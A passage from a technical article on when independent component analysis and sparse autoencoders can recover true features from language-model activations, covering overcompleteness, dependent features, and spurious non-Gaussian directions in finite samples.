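| Features in 768 dimensions | Share of a feature in the variance along its own direction | Excess kurtosis along that direction | Average excess kurtosis along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
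| 768 | 100% | 297 | 1.16 |
| 1,536 | 50% | 74 | 0.58 |
| 7,680 | 10% | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| 76,800 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Even along its own direction, a feature in the tenfold case supplies only a tenth of the variance, and interference supplies the rest. The feature's contribution to the kurtosis is 297 times the square of that share, so it is inversely proportional to the square of the overcompleteness. The background kurtosis along random directions is about 3k divided by the number of features, so it is inversely proportional to the overcompleteness itself. The ratio of the feature's contribution to the background therefore falls from about 256 in the square case to about 26 in the tenfold case.

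Real features need not be so evenly placed. In general, feature i can account for at most a fraction hᵢ of the variance of any score. This is the same fraction that limited the linear reader, with the feature's strength included in aᵢ. A strong feature in an uncrowded part of the space can have a maximum share near 1, but the maximum shares of all the features still add up to 768. The component for "after" in GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298. If its score reaches 22.5 at one position in 850, as in the earlier illustration, the word accounts for 22.5²/850, or 60%, of the score's variance. At most 768/0.6, or 1,280, independent features could have a share that large. Superposition therefore allows some very non-Gaussian components, but most features in a heavily overcomplete network could not produce one.

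### Searching an overcomplete landscape

An excess kurtosis of 3.1 is still a peak against a background of 0.12. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* (2019), Qu, Zhai and colleagues studied when an uphill search will find such peaks. They searched over unit vectors to maximise the sum of the fourth powers of the scores. For a tight frame, this objective has the same expected landscape as κ(v).

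Their theorem assumes a unit-norm tight frame with m directions in n dimensions. The coefficients follow the same test model as for complete dictionaries, with θ, the probability that each is active, between 1/m and 1/3. The dictionary must also be incoherent, meaning that its coherence μ, the largest overlap between two of its directions, is small. It has to be below 1/40, and the overcompleteness K = m/n can be at most

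3 / (1 + 6μ + 6ξ^(3/5) μ^(2/5)),

where ξ is a constant above 64. Finally, the number of samples must be at least of the order of θK⁴n⁶ log(θn/μ). Under these conditions, with high probability, every local maximum is close to one of the feature directions or its opposite. With ξ near 64, close means within about 8 degrees.

With ξ at 64, the theorem as stated covers no overcomplete dictionary in 768 dimensions. It allows a K above 1 only if μ is below about 0.0001. Qu and colleagues cite the Welch bound, by which any dictionary with more directions than dimensions has a coherence μ of at least 1/n, or 0.0013 for n = 768. A dictionary with twice as many features as dimensions would need about 33 billion dimensions. People quote the result as allowing three times as many features as dimensions because the limit on K approaches 3 as μ approaches zero. The required sample size is also out of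 reach, because 768⁶ is 2 × 10¹⁷ before multiplying by the other factors.

In simulations, the search worked with many more features than the theorem covers. Given unlimited data, searches from random starting points found feature directions up to roughly m = n², which would be 590,000 features in 768 dimensions. The dilution formula may explain why the limit is near there. A feature's own contribution, k/K², falls to the level of the random background, 3k/m, when m = n²/3. Qu and colleagues suspect that there are no false maxima even at high overcompleteness, but they have not proved it.

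The L1 methods for complete dictionaries do not carry over directly, because they look for a direction whose scores are sparse, and an overcomplete dictionary may have none. In the tenfold example, about 77 features are active on a typical token, and nearly all of them overlap slightly with any given direction, so the scores are almost never zero. Qu and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for the dictionary's columns instead of the sparse coefficients.

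### What sparsity adds

Kurtosis treats all the other features as noise, but knowing that few features are active at once lets us read each one more accurately. In the tenfold example, before whitening, the score along a feature's own direction is the feature's value, which has a standard deviation of 10 when the feature is active, plus interference with a standard deviation of 3. The best linear estimate explains only 10% of the feature's variance. But if we ignore all scores between −12 and 12, the feature is active on more than nine in ten of the remaining tokens, although we miss three-quarters of the tokens on which it is active.

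Methods that estimate all the active features jointly can do better still. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Sparse optimisation can do this with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

Both comparisons assume a known dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) examines when the data determine the dictionary as well. It assumes that every sample uses at most k of m directions and that no two different codes with at most k active entries give the same activation. The second assumption, called the spark condition, requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, so k can be at most 384 in 768 dimensions.

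With enough samples, any dictionary that reproduces the data exactly using at most k directions per sample then matches the original, as do its codes, up to scale and order. For example, when k = 2, tokens that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, tokens that use features 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet along the direction of feature 1.

Unlike overcomplete ICA, this result recovers the feature values as well as the directions, and it requires neither independence nor non-Gaussianity. It does require exact reconstruction and a great many samples. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k features are enough. For 7,680 features, this is 88 million samples at k = 2 and 300 billion at k = 3. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, though text does not contain every combination of features.

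### When sparse autoencoders recover true features

The uniqueness theorem applies to any method that reconstructs the data exactly with sparse enough codes. Sparse autoencoders need separate theorems because they reconstruct the data only approximately and their encoder is a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified SAE, without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assume the true features are independent and non-negative, and that each is zero with probability S. For certain regular arrangements of the feature directions, they show that an encoder made of the true directions minimises the reconstruction error. Even this optimal SAE can return wrong feature values. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and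 values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

As S approaches 1, hardly any token has two active features, and these errors disappear. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true directions are optimal and, if the SAE has exactly as many entries as features, also the only solution. However, the theorem requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, and an n-dimensional space can contain at most 2n such directions, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions. A network with 77 active features per token is also very far from the limit of at most one.

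A wider SAE no longer has a unique solution, even in the very sparse case. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature, and shows that this loss can be zero even when none of the learned directions matches a true feature.

Training can also get stuck at a solution that does not minimize the error. In one of their examples, two features lie along the axes of a plane and the SAE has two entries. Suppose one entry responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. As long as the same entry responds to both features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error. Zero error is possible, but it requires changing which entry responds to which feature.

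Tang and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, where each feature was zero at least 99% of the time. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.95. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients, found 85% of the features. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty found none. Their best match for each feature had an average similarity of only 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. The choice of SAE therefore made a large difference, even with only 1.3 times as many features as dimensions.

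In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a more positive theorem, this one about the training procedure. They model each activation as a mixture of a few features with non-negative coefficients, drawn from a dictionary with more features than dimensions. Their method, bias adaptation, adjusts the bias of each SAE entry during training so that the entry fires rarely but does not die out. The bias suppresses interference by acting as a threshold, like the cut-off at 12 above. The method provably recovers all the features when the data follow their model and meet further conditions. Their experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters used an extended version that sorts the entries into groups.

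*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability without assuming true features. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Even when the dictionary is the same, the codes can differ. With the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the activation (3, 1) is three times the first plus the second, and also twice the third plus the fourth, so two different codes reconstruct it exactly with two entries each. Nelson and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can occur at any overcomplete dictionary size.

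Their positive theorem excludes it with a condition on overlaps. For a dictionary D and every code z that uses only directions active on one or the other of two observed tokens,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Directions that occur together must then be close to perpendicular. The classical version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every possible set of directions, so nobody can verify it for a large dictionary.

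The theorem also requires that any two features sometimes occur apart, that for each feature some pairs of tokens have only that feature in common, and that the active values vary enough. If two SAEs meet all these conditions and both reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε, their dictionaries and codes agree up to an error that goes to zero as ε does.

### Which assumptions can be checked?

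Nelson and colleagues chose conditions that can be measured on a trained SAE, and measured two of them on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. The dictionaries had 4,096 directions, with 40 active per token.

The reconstruction error is the easier of the two to measure. With every activation scaled to length 1, the average squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for the four kinds of SAE compared. This is too far from zero for the theorem to guarantee much here.

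The overlap measure takes the 80 directions that respond most strongly on each token, sums each direction's squared overlaps with the other 79, and averages the 80 sums. The result was 0.183 for a standard TopK SAE and 0.114 for one trained with a penalty on such overlaps. Eighty random directions would give 79/768, or 0.103, so the penalised dictionary is nearly as well spread as a random one. But this is an average, and δ depends on the worst combination of directions.

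Results on artificial data with 4,096 random directions supported the theory well. An SAE with signed coefficients, the overlap penalty and a five-step encoder reduced the error to 0.001, and the sets of active entries in two runs overlapped by 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four designs, 0.148, but also the lowest overlap between runs, 37.5%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation rather than to the encoder's capacity.

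Researchers can partly check co-occurrence by counting how often two SAE entries are active together and how often only one is active, although a pair that never separates in a sample might do so in more text. The assumptions about true features are much harder to test, because measuring the features' number, sparsity, coherence or independence requires already knowing the features. Using the learned directions instead assumes that the SAE has found them. Shi and colleagues add that an SAE entry with a recognisable meaning is not evidence that a recovery theorem applies.

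Whitening turns any dictionary of independent features into a tight frame, which satisfies one of Qu and colleagues' conditions. The directions can still differ in length, because their squared lengths after whitening are the shares hᵢ. Qu and colleagues could not rule out false maxima in a related problem where whitening leaves the lengths unequal.

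## What if the features depend on one another?

Comon's theorem and its overcomplete extensions assume independent sources, but features of text depend on one another. A passage that mentions dogs, for example, is more likely than average to mention fur. Some kinds of dependence leave the maxima of kurtosis where they were, others move them, and the worst kind removes them.

### High kurtosis in every direction

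Take a vector g of 768 independent standard Gaussians and multiply all its entries by the same random number r, which is 1 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01. Along any direction v, the score is r(v·g), or r times a standard Gaussian. Its second moment is E[r²] = 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and its fourth moment is 3E[r⁴] = 3(0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 302.97. The excess kurtosis is therefore

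κ = 302.97/1.99² − 3 = 73.5.

The calculation does not depend on v, so every direction has this value. The entries of the vector are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is very large, the others usually are too.

Statisticians call such a distribution elliptical. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) point out in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* that elliptical data, like Gaussian data, determine the mixing matrix only up to a rotation. Changing the contrast function does not help, because the scores have the same distribution in every direction. FastICA would still return 768 components, but which ones it returned would depend only on its starting point and random variation in the sample. Unusually long activation vectors can cause such tails in transformers, so null data should keep the original vector lengths.

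An independent source that is active on 3.9% of tokens, with Gaussian strength when active, also has an excess kurtosis of 73.5. But with 768 such sources, a random direction would have an average excess kurtosis of only 0.29, whereas a random direction in the elliptical data has 73.5. Uniqueness depends on how much the kurtosis varies between directions, so high kurtosis in one direction is not enough to show that it is unique.

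A random length does no such damage when there are real features underneath. Let the sources be s = τη, where the entries of η are independent with excess kurtosis kᵢ, and τ is a random length that they all share. If τ is scaled so that E[τ²] = 1, and c stands for E[τ⁴], then

κ(w) = 3(c − 1) + c(w₁⁴k₁ + … + wₙ⁴kₙ).

The shared length multiplies the excess kurtosis in every direction by a factor c and adds a constant, so the maxima stay in place. With the lengths from the example above, c is 25.5 and the constant is 73.5. If 768 features would each have an excess kurtosis of 297 without the shared length, the excess kurtosis with it is about 7,650 along a feature's direction and about 103 along a random direction.

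### Features that occur together

Two sources can also depend on each other without involving the rest. Let both have variance 1, and let e = E[s₁²s₂²], which is 1 if they are independent. If each source is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the other does, the excess kurtosis of a mixture is

κ(w) = w₁⁴k₁ + w₂⁴k₂ + 6w₁²w₂²(e − 1).

Moving a small share ε from the first source to the second changes κ by about ε[6(e − 1) − 2k₁]. The first source is therefore a local maximum if e is below 1 + k₁/3, but not if e is above that value.

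Suppose each source is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength, so that k = 297 and the limit for e is 100. For two sources, e is 1 if they are active independently and reaches 100 if they are always active together with independent strengths. In the second case, the pair has an elliptical distribution in its plane, and every direction in that plane has an excess kurtosis of 297, so a search finds the plane but returns an arbitrary direction in it.

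The outcome is worse if the sources have a fixed strength and only their signs vary. Each source has an excess kurtosis of 97, so the limit for e is 33.3, but e is still 100 when the sources always occur together. The 45-degree mixtures have an excess kurtosis of 197, so the search returns s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ instead of the sources. These mixtures are never active on the same token, and each is active on only 0.5% of tokens, so they also describe the data more sparsely. Sources of this kind stop being local maxima once they share more than a third of their active tokens.

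If two features always occur together with the same strength and sign, they contribute s(a₁ + a₂) to the activation. This is a single source, so no method can separate the two features using the activations alone.

### Parent and child features

"Animal" and "dog" are a different kind of feature, because each is either on or off and "animal" is on whenever "dog" is. Suppose that "animal" is on for 5% of tokens and "dog" for 1%, and that both are independent of all other features. Their correlation is then 0.44. In whitened data, the cosine of the angle between two reading directions equals the correlation between their scores, so these two directions are 64 degrees apart. ICA returns only perpendicular directions, so it cannot return both.

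To see what it returns instead, note that any score in this plane has just three values, one for dogs, one for other animals and one for everything else. Some directions single out one of these groups:

| The direction separates | Share of tokens | Excess kurtosis | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs from everything else | 1% | 95.0 | Local maximum |
| Other animals from everything else | 4% | 20.0 | Local maximum |
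| All animals from everything else | 5% | 15.1 | Local minimum |

The two maxima, "dog" and "animal other than a dog", are almost perpendicular because their scores have a correlation of only −0.02. A search for high kurtosis therefore returns both of them, and it moves away from "animal".

The writing directions change as well. If the network adds a₁ for every animal and also adds a₂ for every dog, the "dog" component has the writing direction a₁ + a₂. The other component has the writing direction a₁ but is inactive on dogs. A researcher who named that component "animal" after its highest-scoring tokens would wrongly conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals.

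### Features that fill a plane

Some features may need more than one direction. For instance, a network could represent the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. If the days are equally common and together occur on 1% of tokens, every direction in the plane of the circle has an excess kurtosis of exactly 147. The projections of the points onto different directions differ only in their moments of order seven or higher.

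Independent subspace analysis allows for such dependence. It divides the sources into groups and assumes that the groups are independent, but sources within a group may depend on each other in any way. Garrote-López and Stephenson call this model partitioned ICA and extend earlier identifiability results to it. In general, one can recover at most each group's subspace, because there may be no special directions inside it, as in the plane for the days of the week.

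An ordinary kurtosis search can still find these subspaces. Let u_B be group B's share of a score's variance, and let κ_B be the excess kurtosis of that group's part of the score. The groups are independent, so the score's excess kurtosis is Σ_B u_B²κ_B. If every κ_B is positive, the earlier argument about moving shares applies to groups as it did to single sources, so each local maximum lies within a single group.

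The researcher can then regroup the components by computing e for each pair. Two perpendicular directions in the plane of the week have an e of 50, and the Gaussian pair that always occurs together has an e of 100. Dependence can also make e less than 1. For example, "dog" and "animal other than a dog" exclude each other and have an e of 0.05.

### What can replace independence?

If the sources are independent, their cross-cumulants (cumulants that involve more than one source) are zero at every order. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that the mixing matrix is unique, up to the sign and arrangement of its columns, if all cross-cumulants of just one order r ≥ 3 are zero and at most one source has a zero cumulant of order r itself. With r = 3, for example, skewed sources may depend on each other in any way that affects only cross-cumulants of order four and higher.

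This does not help with symmetric sources that share a random length. Their third-order cumulants are all zero, and some of their fourth-order cross-cumulants are nonzero because e is not 1. A second theorem covers these sources by allowing cross-terms in which each source appears an even number of times, such as s₁²s₂². When the sources share a length, the theorem requires the entries of η to have different fourth moments.

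In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) found that the weakest condition of this type is pairwise mean independence, where knowing the value of one source does not change the expected value of another, though it may change its variance. They prove that such sources are identifiable except in special cases, and that identifiability is generally lost if even one source's expected value depends on the value of another.

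Elliptical data are also pairwise mean independent, so non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to make the directions unique. If one uses only fourth-order cumulants, the directions are unique exactly when all the sources have different fourth cumulants.

Pairwise mean independence makes every source a stationary point of κ, where the slope is zero, but not necessarily a maximum. In the earlier example, two features always occur together on 1% of tokens, and the first has strength +1 or −1. If the strength of the second follows a uniform distribution centred on zero, their excess kurtosis is 97 and 177. Both sources are local minima in their plane, and the maxima are two mixtures with a value of 222. These mixtures are about 76 degrees apart, so the two sources are the only stationary directions that are perpendicular to each other. A method that looks for perpendicular stationary directions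 therefore finds the sources, but a search for the highest kurtosis does not. If both features have strength ±1, the two mixtures are also perpendicular, and fourth-order cumulants cannot be used to tell which pair is the sources.

Ribot and colleagues found the same failure in simulations. They changed a two-dimensional distribution step by step, from independent sources to sources that were only pairwise mean independent. About 60% of the way along, FastICA and two other ICA methods stopped recovering the true sources, while their own method recovered them throughout. But their method becomes impractical in high dimensions, because the number of random starts it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² with the dimension n.

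They also analysed electrical recordings from a person's scalp, reduced to five dimensions. Even the best ICA solution left cross-terms 54% as large as the whole fourth-order cumulant array, so the recordings do not appear to contain five independent sources. Under the weaker condition of pairwise mean independence, the terms that should have been zero came to only 9%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because pairwise mean independence requires only 20 of the array's 70 distinct entries to be zero, while independence requires 65.

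### Correlated features

All of these conditions still require uncorrelated sources, so they exclude pairs such as "animal" and "dog". *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) studies correlated concepts in image models. In one example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training images have a dark background. Explaining the error requires separating "dark" from "jack-o'-lantern", two concepts that usually appear together.

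Neither principal component analysis nor ICA is guaranteed to recover correlated concepts, so Leemann and colleagues use the concepts' effects on the image instead of their distribution. Suppose that small changes in different concepts alter different pixels, as changes in the colours of a bird's wings and head do. Suppose also that the network's activations are a linear function of the concepts and are unaffected by image changes with other causes. The gradients of the correct concept scores then involve separate sets of pixels, so one can search for directions with this property. A less strict version only requires the concepts' effects on the image to be perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues prove that both versions recover the concepts up to scale and order, even if the concepts are Gaussian or strongly dependent. In their experiments, the recovered concepts matched the true ones up to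 29% better than those found by competing methods.

The method does not carry over directly to language models, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount and features such as tone and topic may affect the same words. The method also assumes that there are as many concepts as dimensions.

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) assumes a lack of symmetry instead of independence. The hidden variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, and a piecewise linear function, such as a ReLU network, turns them into the data. One condition is that no affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift) leaves the mixture unchanged. The elliptical example violates this condition because it is a mixture of two Gaussians that stays the same under every rotation.

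Under this and further conditions on the function, Wu proves that the data determine the function and the distribution of the hidden variables up to a single affine map, whether or not the variables are independent. An affine map can mix all the variables, so this result doesn't identify individual features. To recover the separate coordinates, Wu also assumes that the variables are independent within each Gaussian of the mixture. They can still depend on each other overall, because each variable's distribution can vary with which Gaussian a data point comes from.

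Suppose half of all tokens come from code and half from prose. In code, two independent Gaussian features have variances 1 and 4, and in prose they have variances 4 and 1. Over all tokens, each feature has an excess kurtosis of 1.08, while their 45-degree mixtures have the same variance in both contexts and are exactly Gaussian. The two feature directions can be identified because their variances change differently between code and prose. If both features were stronger in code by the same factor, the pair would be elliptical and no direction would be more non-Gaussian than any other.

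### Sparsity or independence? The dispute over brain imaging

Neuroscientists had already debated what ICA finds when sources are not independent. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, and researchers use ICA to split the recordings into maps of brain activity. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, succeed because the maps are sparse.

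Part of their evidence came from simulations with two artificial maps, each with a rectangle of active points on a noisy background. Moving one rectangle changed the dependence between the maps. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the area, both algorithms failed in one setting where the maps were independent but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded however much the rectangles overlapped.

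Daubechies and colleagues then showed three volunteers two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The wedges were statistically independent within the disk at one of the three overlaps tested, but the algorithms did not recover the brain's responses noticeably better there. The algorithms did better in most cases when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the volume analyzed.

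Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They recreated the artificial maps and measured their kurtosis. They kept the sources independent throughout and added a case with a very large active region. They also tested ICA-EBM, an ICA algorithm that adapts to more kinds of distribution. The table gives each algorithm's separation error on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider errors below 0.1 good.

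| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4% and 5%) | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium (15% and 20%) | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large (48% and 50%) | 0.001 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA, used here with the kurtosis contrast, failed where the kurtosis was close to zero, much as it would for an on–off feature that is on for 21% of tokens. Standard InfoMax is designed for sources whose distributions have a single sharp peak, but the medium and large sources have two peaks. Both algorithms did best with the very large regions, which are the least sparse by count of active voxels. Inactive voxels are rare in those regions, and they produce high kurtosis just as rare active voxels do.

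Daubechies and colleagues had also reported that both algorithms could separate sparse sources with Gaussian distributions, which ICA should not be able to do. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source was actually a mixture of two Gaussians with different variances and had an excess kurtosis above 3.

The reply convincingly explains the failures on independent maps and refutes the claim that sparsity decides the outcome, but it does not show that independence does. Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the checkerboard experiment, and they accept as well known that ICA can separate some dependent sources. Both sets of simulations fit a simpler account, in which each algorithm succeeds when the sources have the shape its contrast favours. A high-kurtosis component from a language model is therefore no evidence that the network's features are independent.

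### Dependence left over in word embeddings

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measures how much dependence remains after ICA on word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector. It computes e for pairs of components and finds that pairs with high values have related meanings. For example, e is particularly high for a component for dishes and one for beer, but close to 1 for the dishes component and one for polymaths.

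If two components are zero on most words and their strengths are unrelated, e is roughly how many times more often than chance they are active on the same word. The high values therefore suggest that words about food tend to activate several food components at once. A random length shared by all components would have raised e for every pair, to 25.5 in the elliptical example, so the values near 1 count against that explanation. The components are not fully independent, but this alone does not make their directions wrong. When a pair's signs are random, its directions remain local maxima of kurtosis as long as e is below 1 + k/3, which is high for rare features.

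## How much data is needed before the best direction is more than noise?

The theorems so far mostly describe the exact distribution of the activations, which a researcher could only know with unlimited text. In practice, researchers search a finite sample for the direction that looks least Gaussian. In pure Gaussian noise, every direction has a true excess kurtosis of zero, but the best direction in a sample can have a much higher measured value by chance.

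### A direction through one token

The excess kurtosis of n points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, measured along a direction chosen beforehand, has a standard error of about √(24/n), which is 0.005 for a million points. The largest value grows only slowly with the number of random directions tried. Among 32,768 directions, the number Liu and Han tried, it would be about four standard errors above zero, or 0.02 for a million points.

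A search does far better because it can fit the direction to the data. Take n whitened points in d dimensions and point the direction straight at one of them. A typical point has length √d, so its own score is √d, while the other scores are close to a standard Gaussian. The chosen point adds (√d)⁴/n to the average fourth power, so

κ ≈ d²/n.

| Dimensions | Tokens | Score of the chosen token | Excess kurtosis | Standard error for a direction fixed beforehand |
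|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000,000 | 27.7 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 48.0 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 27.7 | 59 | 0.05 |

Even the smallest of these values is 120 standard errors from zero, so the usual standard error doesn't show whether a direction found by search is more than noise.

The direction can also point at several tokens at once. If it is the normalised sum of k whitened activations, each of those tokens scores about √(d/k), and the excess kurtosis is about d²/(kn). With 10,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, for any ten tokens, some direction gives each a score of about 8.8 and has an excess kurtosis of about 5.9. A researcher who read those ten tokens in context might well find something they have in common.

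A real feature's excess kurtosis has to exceed these values. In the earlier example with ten times as many features as dimensions, the excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction was 3.1. That is well above the 0.59 that one token can produce in a sample of a million, but far below the 59 it can produce in a sample of 10,000.

The log-cosh contrast depends much less on single tokens. In a million tokens with 768 dimensions, the average of log cosh along the direction through one token is only 0.0002 below the Gaussian value of 0.375. But a search with any contrast can fit its direction to noise.

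### What pure noise can be made to look like

How far this fitting can go depends on the ratio of dimensions, d, to data points, n. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied Gaussian data with no structure as both d and n grow.

If d/n, the ratio of dimensions to data points, goes to infinity, then for any distribution with mean zero, some projection comes arbitrarily close to it. With more dimensions than points, one can choose the desired scores and then solve n linear equations for the direction. The only constraint is that the direction must have length 1, which limits the size of the scores. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, restate the bound: projections can approximate any distribution with a second moment of at most d/n − 1. With twice as many dimensions as points, this includes every distribution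 with mean zero and variance 1, such as two tight clusters of equal size.

Some biological data has this shape. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (Cui and Zhou, 2019) analysed seven tables of gene activity in single cells, one of which had 3,576 genes but only 253 cells. Projection pursuit kept cells of the same type together less well than principal component analysis did.

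If d/n tends to a constant, some projections are still non-Gaussian, but they cannot have every possible distribution. When there are more points than dimensions, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the scores and that of a Gaussian is at most of the order of √((d/n) log(n/d)). Montanari and Zhou add that no projection can then approach a purely discrete distribution, so none can produce the two tight clusters.

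For Gaussian data and some similar distributions, all projections become Gaussian if d/n goes to zero, which strengthens the Diaconis–Freedman result about most directions. Bickel and colleagues also found that when d/n tends to a constant, all projections that use only a few of the original variables look Gaussian in the limit. This second result is little help in the residual stream, where a feature may lie along any direction.

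For d/n between these extremes, Montanari and Zhou measured the departure from a Gaussian by the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square amount the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that the largest distance over all directions tends to √(d/n). For 768 dimensions, this is 0.028 with a million tokens and 0.28 with 10,000. A Gaussian that is slightly too wide can reach this limit, and whitening removes that kind of departure.

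These theorems describe the overall shape of the distribution, so they are compatible with the table, where 2,304 dimensions and a million tokens gave an excess kurtosis of 5.3 although d/n is only 0.002. One point in a million has almost no effect on the shape, but it can dominate an average of fourth powers. A histogram of the scores would show an ordinary bell curve with one token far outside it. The shape becomes Gaussian in every direction if d/n goes to zero, but the kurtosis does so only if d²/n also goes to zero.

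### Which of these directions can an algorithm find?

A direction may exist without any practical way to find it, since the number of directions to check grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, Montanari and Zhou (2024) described a set of distributions that a family of fast iterative algorithms can find as projections of pure noise when n/d tends to a constant. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) then determined exactly which distributions Lipschitz algorithms can find. This class includes many gradient-based methods, and its members' output changes at most in proportion to a change in the data, by a factor that does not grow with the dimension. Nobody has yet determined the full set of distributions that projections of the noise can have.

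The condition is simple if we ignore the signs of the scores. We can think of each score as the sum of many tiny Gaussian steps, which is Gaussian if every step has the standard size. An algorithm can in effect make the step size depend on the path so far, but the mean squared deviation from the standard size must be at most d/n at every stage.

The kurtosis rises when the steps are larger for scores already far from zero and smaller for scores near it. When d/n is small, this rule gives an excess kurtosis of up to about 8.5√(d/n), or 0.24 for a million tokens in 768 dimensions. The reverse rule gives −0.24. These directions get their kurtosis from slight shifts in many tokens, so removing the top few tokens would not expose them as noise. In 768 dimensions, the direction through a single token has higher kurtosis than the first rule can produce until the dataset reaches about six million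 tokens.

Huang and colleagues suggest using their result to detect structure in data. If an algorithm of this class returns a projection that it could not reach in noise, the projection is evidence of structure.

### Spikes and bumps

ICA users ran into the problem long before these theorems. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) calls it overlearning and demonstrates it on artificial signals and magnetic recordings of brain activity. When the data had too few samples or too much noise, ICA returned signals that were flat except for a single spike, which is what projecting the data onto the direction through one data point produces.

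Särelä and Vigário found slowly changing signals harder to deal with. The false components in these signals had broad bumps instead of spikes, and they argued that this problem has no remedy within the strict ICA model. Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018), in *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, studied short recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. ICA failed to separate brain signals from muscle signals when these recordings had many channels, and earlier work had attributed this failure to overlearning. Sebek and colleagues suppressed the effect by running ICA separately in several smaller subspaces.

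Text resembles a slowly changing signal, because tokens from one document share a topic and a style. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and a random vector shared by all tokens in a document accounts for a tenth of the variance of each activation. In 768 dimensions, a direction along one document's shared vector then has an excess kurtosis of about 5, compared with 0.59 for a direction through a single token when all tokens are independent. Scores along the document's direction, plotted in text order, would show a bump one document long. The number of documents can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

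### How much data does a real direction need?

With enough data, real structure stands out. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, considered data with a few non-Gaussian directions and an independent, nearly Gaussian remainder. If d/n is small enough and the tails are not too heavy, the sample's Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian is close to the true value in all directions at once. The directions with the largest distances then lie mostly in the non-Gaussian subspace. The required d/n depends on the tails, which are long for rare features. The paper does not give an efficient algorithm to find the maximum.

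*A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (2026) gives a weaker condition. The excess kurtosis of an equal mixture of R sources shrinks in proportion to 1/R, so with T samples, R can be at most on the order of κ√T, where κ is the largest excess kurtosis of any source. For κ = 297 and a million tokens, this allows nearly 300,000 sources. But the condition only compares the kurtosis with the sampling error of a single direction. For the mixture to exceed the excess kurtosis of 0.59 that a search can get from one token, it can have at most about 500 sources.

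The amount of data needed also depends on the algorithm. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, asked how many samples FastICA needs to find a single non-Gaussian direction in otherwise Gaussian, whitened data. In their main example, the hidden source is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus noise.

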